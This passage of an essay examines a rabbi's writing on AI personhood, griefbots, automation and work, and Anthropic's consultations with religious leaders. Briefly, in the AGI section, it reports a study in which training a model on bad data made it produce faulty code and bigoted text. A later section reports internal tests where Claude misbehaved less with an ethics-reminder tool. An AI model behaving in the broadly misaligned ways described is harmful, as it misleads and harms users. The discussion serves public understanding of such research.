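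In his Shalom Hartman Institute conversation with Kurtzer, Kalman told a parable by the Maharal of Prague's brother, an early Jewish opponent of the printing press. A beggar borrows fine clothes from several people, and a second beggar takes him for a rich man and asks him for money. The Maharal's brother meant that books only borrow the wisdom of living people. Kalman applied the parable to AI, which can give an impression of great depth that "isn't always there". The parable also illustrates a problem with Kalman's account of personhood, which asks people to give weight to what they perceive, because the second beggar's mistake was to trust what he perceived.

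Other Jewish critics have similar worries. Wolkenfeld told J. that people normally speak because they have something to express, so users find it almost impossible to accept that an AI has nothing inside it. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a Chabad group for Jews in technology, wrote in a blog post quoted by Jewish Insider that ascribing emotions, consciousness and a soul to AI risks turning an instrument "into an idol". This is less of a problem for Kalman because he prefers to see AI as humanity's child, and people do not worship their children. But he concedes that the image puts humans in God's place and has a hint of heresy.

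Kalman's best defence is that nobody has a better test. Navon acknowledges that the proposed tests for machine consciousness remain in doubt. People also judge one another by outward signs. Unlike a person, though, a machine may give those signs because a company designed it to.

Kalman describes degrees of personhood but does not list any rights or duties that go with them, and it would help if he said what a partial person is owed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper from Google, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society confers and can divide up. On this approach, a society could ask what each obligation was for, and could forbid cruelty to a machine without letting it own property. Kalman's degrees of personhood might work in the same way. The paper also discusses how manipulative design can exploit people through companionship.

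### Replicas of the dead

AI replicas of dead people are a good test of the theory because their makers want them to seem like particular people. In an episode of his podcast listed as The Times of Israel's *Ghost in the Machine*, Kalman spoke to Muhammad Ahmad, a machine-learning researcher. When Ahmad learned that his father was dying, he began building a text simulation of him so that his children could know their grandfather.

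*Should Jews use artificial intelligence to bring back the dead?*, published in The Forward in December 2024, considers AI replicas of people who have died. Kalman likes the question because families can still decide it for themselves, as they do when choosing a casket, whereas professors had no say in whether AI would change their assignments. He finds no ready-made Jewish answer, and he doubts that the biblical ban on necromancy is compelling. He compares the replicas to Torah study, in which students set up conversations between rabbis who lived centuries apart. These conversations leave out most of the dead, especially women, and their purpose is to guide the living. A replica could likewise help someone who wants one more conversation after a sudden death, but it does harm if it lets mourners pretend that the person is still alive.

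The comparison has a limit. Students who work out what a medieval rabbi would have said know that the argument is their own, but when a replica produces new sentences in a dead parent's voice, the family may take them as the parent's views.

Kalman deals with this danger in a longer essay published by AI and Faith, *The Best Griefbot is a Dumb Griefbot*. A griefbot is software that imitates someone who has died. Kalman advises users and companies to build only "narrow" griefbots, trained on the person's exchanges with one friend or a small group, rather than "general" ones, which would try to copy the person in every situation. Narrow griefbots raise fewer problems of consent because the friend already has the messages, whereas pooling everyone's data could expose far more of a person's life than they expected. A general griefbot's errors are also harder to spot. If a son lived a block away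 and a daughter across the country, their parent's digital records would show the two relationships very differently, and the griefbot might misrepresent the one that happened mostly in person. Relatives could also use a general griefbot to argue about what their mother "would have wanted".

His final reason is that a general griefbot might be sentient. If so, a family might wrong it by keeping it from changing so that it stayed true to the dead person. But if they let it grow, it could become someone they did not recognise.

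Kalman says nobody thinks narrow griefbots are sentient, and he raises no concern about duties towards them. Yet one could seem entirely human to the one friend who uses it, so by the standard of the personhood essay it should have at least a weak claim. He could answer that it fails outside that friendship and so does not behave like a whole person. Even so, his advice depends on what might be happening inside the machine, which brings him closer to Navon than his other writing suggests.

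### Wages and machine-made matzah

Kalman connects the status of machines to the treatment of workers. He told Kurtzer that AI can copy what people do but nobody treats it like a person, and he called that more or less its "entire value proposition". An employer owes software no pay or rest, which makes it easy to devalue people who do the same work. He expected people to try using AI in every job, and said that where it succeeds, "maybe it shouldn't work". He predicted losses of creative work and especially of entry-level jobs.

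In the nineteenth century, rabbis argued over a smaller case: whether machines could be used to make matzah, the unleavened bread that Jews eat at Passover. Kalman's teaching handout, *Principles of Jewish Labor For the Next Century*, opens with Rabbi Shlomo Kluger of Galicia, who wanted to forbid the machines. His first reason was that they would rob the poor of the baking wages they relied on to pay for an expensive festival. He was also thinking of people with middling incomes who received nothing from the traditional Passover charity and got by on this work.

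Rabbi Yosef Shaul Nathanson replied that people bake matzah to fulfil a religious obligation, and asked what that had to do with the poor. He argued that a man with a large household could surely bake without hiring anyone. This answer is fair if Kluger meant that the poor had a right to the work. But one family baking its own matzah costs the bakers only a little income, while a machine can eliminate all of it at once.

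Kluger's argument also has a gap, because a town could buy the machine and add the savings to its charity fund. Everyone might then be better off, provided someone collected the money and gave it to the people who used to earn it. The same condition applies to AI, but it is harder to meet because much of the savings may go to companies with no ties to the people who lose their jobs.

The handout gives both opinions without favoring either, but Kalman plainly thinks the wages mattered. When Kurtzer mentioned machine matzah as a fairly harmless case of rabbis resisting a technology and then accepting it, Kalman pointed out that it had put widows and orphans out of work. His advice to Jewish institutions using AI is milder than Kluger's. He says they should make sure it does not take away people's dignity, and discuss their policies with younger staff, who tend to use AI more and whose careers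 it is more likely to damage.

### Rome, Persia and Betzalel

In his essays for My Jewish Learning, Kalman asks what work and technology are for. In *What is Civilization For?* he retells a Talmudic story in which the nations line up before God in the distant future to defend their achievements. The Romans say they built markets and bathhouses and amassed silver and gold so that Jews could study Torah. The Persians say the same of their bridges and wars. God does not believe them and says the markets were for prostitution, the bathhouses for pleasure and the bridges for collecting tolls and taxes.

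Kalman calls the story a revenge fantasy, but he likes it because the rabbis ask what a civilization should achieve. Jews had little money or power to build on a grand scale, so they found their purpose in study, which brings no economic benefit and goes best in a society that works well. He writes that space travel may be humanity's destiny but also serves military interests, and that grand stories about progress can hide such motives and falsely suggest that everyone agrees. He recommends that people work out how they want to spend their time, whether on Torah, poetry or rock climbing, and then judge which technologies help.

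God's reply to the Romans suggests judging a technology by how people actually use it and who profits, which is a stricter test than Kalman's. Clarity about values gives people limited power unless they can also influence what companies build, since someone who knows she wants to write poetry still has to pay rent.

*Revaluing Labor*, from March 2025, is about manual work. Kalman writes that a third of American workers were in manufacturing in 1953 and fewer than 8% are today. He looks for a model in Betzalel, the craftsman who builds the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary, in Exodus. In rabbinic tradition, Moses could not understand God's instructions for making the menorah, the sanctuary's lampstand, but Betzalel had the skill to build it. Betzalel also had to teach trades to a people just out of slavery. Kalman sees him as a forerunner of the rabbis, who interpret and teach.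 He complains that the rabbis never claimed Betzalel as one because people who work with words look down on people who work with their hands. Kalman thinks physical work develops endurance, precision and attention.

The essay argues for giving manual work more prestige, but Kalman's own business shows that prestige does little to offset higher prices. He used to print his books in Michigan, but that stopped being economically viable, and most are now printed in China. He does not support every attempt to reverse this trend. In an opinion piece listed on his author page at The Forward, he argued that President Trump's tariffs would stifle Jewish innovation by raising manufacturing costs.

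These texts offer people who lose paid work reasons to think that a life can be worthwhile without a salary. This matters because, as Krieger told Jewish Insider, people have long tied their worth to their profession. The Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, defines a large city as one with ten "idlers", a line Kalman includes in his handout. But several texts in the handout stress the need for income. Rabbi Shimon bar Yohai says the Torah was given only to those who eat manna, since nobody can sit and study without knowing where food and clothes will come from. Another passage says that without flour there is no Torah. Study could give an unemployed accountant a purpose, but only Kluger's argument in this collection deals directly with who should support people who lose their jobs to machines.

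### AGI and catastrophic risk

Kalman says much less about AGI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or human extinction than about work and personhood. In these essays and the Kurtzer conversation, he gives no odds or dates for any of these. He told Kurtzer that nobody knows where AI will be in three years, and that forecasts range from AI staying at roughly its current level to "everyone on earth being dead". He mentioned the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but did not say whether he agreed with it. He added that the uncertainty helps technology companies because it keeps everyone else from picturing what is coming.

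Kurtzer was sceptical. He recalled the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000, and said no one had explained to him how AI would kill everybody. Kalman answered that people with a scenario in mind keep quiet because "they know the AIs are listening", and left the subject for another conversation. He may have been half joking, and the book he had mentioned does describe a scenario at length.

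In the personhood essay, Kalman compares developers' fear that an AI will go wrong with God's experience of humanity. He jokes that what developers call the alignment problem is what Jews call "all of history". The Bible shows people struggling to do right long after God gave them the law at Sinai, so Kalman thinks developers should feel trepidation about instructing a creation of their own.

Kalman told Kurtzer that he was encouraged by a study in which researchers deliberately trained AI on bad data. The AI went wrong in many ways at once, producing faulty code as well as racist, misogynistic and antisemitic text. He took this to mean that good behaviours are linked too, and that developers who push a model towards good behaviour in general will also reduce its antisemitism. The finding is also a cause for concern, because it means that a narrow fault in training can spread through the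 rest of a model's behaviour.

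## Religious advice to AI companies and governments

In 2025 Kalman told Jewish readers not to expect their tradition to influence AI developers directly. In April 2026 he was a guest at a gathering on AI and religion in San Francisco, hosted by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote afterwards in the newsletter post "Faith in Anthropic" that he had arrived quite sceptical and left hopeful.

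### Inside the meetings

Anthropic staff first met with about fifteen Christians over two days in late March. A two-day meeting in April was for religious minorities. Jewish Insider, citing Politico, lists Confucian, Hindu, Jewish, Latter-day Saint, Sikh, Unitarian Universalist, African indigenous, Islamic and Taoist guests. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, counts more than a dozen such meetings in all.

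The company wanted help with Claude's constitution, a 30,000-word document published in January that describes the values it hopes to give the model. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) said the talks might also affect which behaviours the company tests for. Anthropic was asking what these traditions had learned about how good character forms, and did not want to adopt any one tradition's worldview. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended in March, gave the practical reason in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*: Anthropic cannot write a rule for every case Claude will meet, so it tries to give the model a general disposition to behave well.

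Kalman had promised to keep the April discussion private and told Jewish Insider little about it. Other guests have said more. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i venture capitalist, spent two days at Anthropic that month, probably at the same meeting. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, she recalls a discussion of how to train a model to reduce loneliness. The room went quiet after one participant said she had told Claude to take all the time it needed and it had replied with something close to gratitude. Nicholas took the reply as a reminder that a life is worth more than its output, though a model trained on human writing could produce the same words without feeling any gratitude.

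Mois Navon, who reads the Jewish sources on personhood more strictly than Kalman does, also took part in the company's meetings. He describes them in a Vox interview that Rinaldi (2026) published in Italian in *L'IA ha un'anima?*. Navon approved of how the constitution combines basic rules with judgment, and said Jewish moral education works similarly because nobody can write everything down. He objected mostly to the idea that Claude might be conscious, since he believes that only biological creatures are. After arguing the point for about twelve hours, he told the staff that they had better hope he was right, because otherwise they were creating slaves. By his account, they agreed with the logic but said that every other lab was doing the same and that at least they were kind to theirs, to which he replied that this made them good slave owners.

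Navon remembers people who believed Claude was conscious. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the project, has said only that he is uncertain whether it is. Even uncertainty is awkward under Navon's rule about reasonable doubt, which would have anyone with such doubt treat Claude as a full person rather than merely be kind to it. Navon himself has no such doubt.

### A portal to humans

According to *Faith in Anthropic*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the post, Kalman argues that companies like Anthropic have a deep-seated wish to engage with human wisdom but cannot do so without engaging with religious wisdom. He sees the first signs of a "revolution" in which Silicon Valley stops thinking of religion as "niche and divisive" and treats it as "a portal to humans and the experience of being human".

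If wisdom means texts, the inference is sound, but the company needs to do little about it. Models have already absorbed enormous amounts of scripture, commentary and preaching, as Kalman points out about Jewish writing. A meeting adds something only if the guests know things that are hard to get from books, such as how a congregation stays together after a quarrel or what helps a mourner in the second month. The word "portal" suggests he means this kind of knowledge.

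The anthropologist Webb Keane raises a related worry in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). He says people often think of religion as a rule book, which fits the Abrahamic religions best and leaves out the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways believers live. A company that tries to extract moral principles from religion may therefore favour some traditions and distort others. Kalman's phrase avoids treating religion as a rule book, but "engaging" with religion could mean anything from asking for an opinion to accepting a veto. Two days with scholars and clergy also give a narrow view of religious life.

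The post is also somewhat at odds with Kalman's 2025 opinion piece on "human alignment" in J. Weekly, which was about the speed of technological change. He wrote that mechanical clocks took at least a century to spread, and that the iPhone had been on sale for almost a decade before half of American adults owned a smartphone, whereas AI goes from theory to product in weeks. The AI summit in Paris that February had convinced him that governments would not slow AI down, because they see it as a matter of national security. He also thought the public had come to see each new technology as a wave that people must either surf or drown in, and had left policy experts to judge it.

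Kalman thinks the experts can handle only part of that job. They can write policies for values that are already clear, such as protecting privacy or not encouraging self-harm. They cannot resolve people's general anxieties about losing their jobs, about romances with robots or about an internet full of generated text, because society has not worked out what it wants. He wants religious communities to help work that out.

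In that plan, communities deliberate first, a step that Anthropic's meetings can easily skip. Kalman complained in the opinion piece that experts end up speaking for the public as a third party. A rabbi or professor whom a company invites is also a third party, unless a community has already deliberated. He also wrote that Jewish thought was "nowhere near sufficiently equipped" to give strong ethical guidance. The April meeting gave him a reason to think that a company would listen, but it did not resolve his doubt about whether Jewish thought was ready to offer that guidance.

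### The encyclical and small experiments

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of about 40,000 words on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Olah spoke at the presentation. Leo calls on people to "disarm" AI, by which he means rejecting the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. He also argues that nobody should impose algorithmic power from above, in secret and without consulting others.

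The pope grounds human dignity in the image of God. The Immanent Frame's *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* says the encyclical presents humans as embodied, relational and emotional beings with a conscience. This view excludes the degrees of personhood that Kalman would consider for machines. Tomer Persico, Kalman's colleague at the Hartman Institute, warns in *What the Pope Is Telling Us* that if human worth depended on intelligence alone, an AI could eventually have a greater claim to dignity than humans. Kalman's hybrid view has a similar weakness, because it considers how human something seems, and a lifelike machine could seem very human.

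In his response to the encyclical, Kalman welcomes Judaism's lack of a centre and also calls on local religious leaders to "play with AI in both ideas and activities", as the Berkman Klein Center quotes him. One advantage of local experiments is that mistakes stay small. If a synagogue's evening of study with a chatbot goes badly, no other synagogue has to repeat it, whereas a pope teaches for a whole church and cannot easily withdraw an encyclical. In theology, too, two rabbis can teach opposite views of what people owe a machine, and Jews need not choose between them.

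Small experiments help other congregations only if somebody records and compares them. No Jewish organization is an obvious choice to do this, though Kalman's research group at Hartman could try. Congregations are also limited to experimenting with how their members use AI, since they cannot test other ways of training it.

Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria and Sam Arbesman, a scientist-in-residence at a venture capital firm, have made a similar case for small steps. Jewish Insider reports that they responded to utopian hopes for AI with *tikkun olam*, the idea of repairing the world, which they think people should do gradually. They cite Rabbi Akiva, who was encouraged by seeing water wear away stone drop by drop. This approach is slow, however, and Kalman has argued since 2023 that Jews do not have much time.

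Much of the publicity for both posts came from institutions connected with Kalman. The Berkman Klein Center publicised both, along with the Jewish Insider article, which quotes Kalman and the centre's executive director, Alex Pascal. That article gave "Faith in Anthropic" one sentence and did not examine its argument. Scientific American's report on Anthropic's meetings relied on two Christian participants.

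### Kosher supervision as a model

Kalman brought a religious model, kosher supervision, to a legal and policy audience when he discussed it on *Scaling Laws* with its host, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law.

A food company that wants a kosher seal applies to a private agency and pays it. The agency checks every ingredient and the equipment, then sends an inspector, called a *mashgiach*, to the factory. Some visits are unannounced, and some kinds of production need an inspector present at all times. If the company passes, the agency licenses its trademarked symbol for the packaging, and it can later withdraw the licence. No law requires certification, but companies seek it because enough shoppers will not buy food without the seal, and because certified manufacturers need certified ingredients from their suppliers.

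This is much more than the Faith-AI Covenant has offered the companies. That initiative brought Anthropic and OpenAI together with religious leaders in New York in April. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting, and Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives came. Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis told them that knowledge without guardrails can be very dangerous, citing the forbidden tree in Eden. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a key partner in the project, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) that "regulation can't keep up". She hopes for a set of norms that companies will abide by, whereas a kosher agency has inspectors and a seal that a company can lose, as well as norms.

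An AI inspector would need access to the model and to the developer's test results, and would have to return after each update. The developer would presumably pay, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Kosher agencies face the same temptation, but observant shoppers are careful about which seals they trust, and an agency known to be lax loses its value to manufacturers. Most people who use AI are much less careful.

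Religious communities could be the exception. Haredi rabbis in Israel already certify "kosher" phones that block the internet, and phone companies supply them because many customers follow the rabbis' advice. Jewish schools could likewise require AI tutors to carry a seal, perhaps one certifying that the tutor never poses as a human friend. A small religion could then change a product without persuading a legislature or a majority of users, which fits Kalman's hopes for local experiments.

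The comparison works less well for the models themselves. A factory has a finite list of ingredients, but people can use a language model in endless ways, so an inspector can only sample what it does. So far, AI certifiers also lack a checklist as old or as detailed as the one for kosher food. Kosher certification works because Jews agree well enough on what to check, despite the disagreement over its purpose that Kalman raised with Koppel. Perhaps AI certifiers could likewise agree on tests without sharing a philosophy.

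A deeper difference is that people who eat uncertified food choose it for themselves, while someone who uses an uncertified AI to defraud or attack others harms people who had no say in the purchase. Kalman's own case for acting on AI rests on abuse of this kind, and abusers will not look for a seal. A voluntary scheme might therefore suit tutors and companion apps, while the most dangerous abilities would need a law. A government could make inspection compulsory, but the scheme would then depend on the state and lose much of what makes the kosher example attractive.

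### Whether the advice changes anything

Religious advisers may give a company moral standing and get nothing in return. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that meetings between technology companies and religious leaders were a distraction "at best". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that talk of making AI good assumes companies should build it. Pascal made a similar point to Jewish Insider and said he hoped faith leaders were telling the companies that so few people should not hold so much power.

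Some of the Christians at the March meeting wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, according to a Washington Post extract in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. The company had recently clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Green came away thinking the staff were sincere, and he told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if they were not. Navon also thought the staff were sincere. But the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives mean what they say, and would instead look at what the companies do and what their business model rewards.

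There is little evidence that that test has been met. Green recalled that people at his meeting wondered what to do with the information, and Navon left without knowing what Anthropic would use.

The company has described one result that it could measure. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the conversation kept returning to mentors who act as an external conscience. This led Anthropic to give Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used it just before consequential actions, and in experiments that built the tool into its decisions, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic had not yet established how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The announcement included no figures and described an experiment, not a change to the product.

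So far as Kalman has answered the suspicion, he has pointed to Anthropic's motives. He told Jewish Insider that the company finds itself with "huge amounts of power" and is trying to learn how to use it responsibly. He is stricter with religious denominations, whose AI policies he expects to require them to give something up. Applying that standard to Anthropic would mean asking what the company has given up because of the advice it received.

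This is hard for outsiders to answer because the promise of privacy keeps them from comparing the advice with what the company did next. Navon (2026) made it a little easier by publishing *Claude's Constitution*, a critique of the January text that he wrote in response to Anthropic's request for feedback. Readers can check a later version of that text for his suggestions. Anthropic could go further by publishing the main recommendations from each meeting with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

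The Cosmos Institute's essay argues that Anthropic asked religious traditions how to form Claude's character but hardly asked what Claude's users should remain able to do for themselves. When the writer asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, Clark said the company had not measured this. Kalman is well placed to press the question, since his case against AI sermons rests partly on the same concern.

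### When religions disagree

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, but moral beliefs do not average well. If one tradition holds that no machine can be a person and another holds that some machine is fully a person, the midpoint is that the machine is partly a person. This is a third doctrine that both traditions would reject, and it is close to Kalman's own view.

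The Faith-AI Covenant has the same difficulty. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". Norms that they all accept may be too bland to interest Kalman, who looks for points on which religions differ. If religion is a portal to human experience, a company can learn from several religions that reach different conclusions.

That is a good answer as long as the company is only trying to understand people. It is less helpful when a user asks Claude about abortion or the care of a dying parent. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political views with equal depth, but the Cosmos Institute points out that the model reconciles any conflict between them before the user sees an answer. Rabbi Zohar Atkins suggested to Jewish Insider that a "Talmudic" AI could offer counterarguments or several perspectives from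 the start. Users would then see the disagreement, though a Catholic who asked what the Church teaches might not want that teaching presented as one opinion among many.

Kosher supervision offers another way to live with disagreement, since agencies with different standards operate side by side and shoppers choose which to trust. Religious bodies could certify different AI products in the same way. They would find it harder to certify the underlying model this way, because a company may train one model and supply it to everyone.

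When its advisers disagree, the company can also choose which advice to follow. Kalman and Navon are both Jewish scholars, and both met Anthropic that spring. Going by their published views, Kalman could tell the company that it may owe Claude some limited consideration. Navon argues that Claude is a tool, and that anyone who sincerely believes otherwise is keeping a slave. Kalman's advice is much easier for a company to accept.
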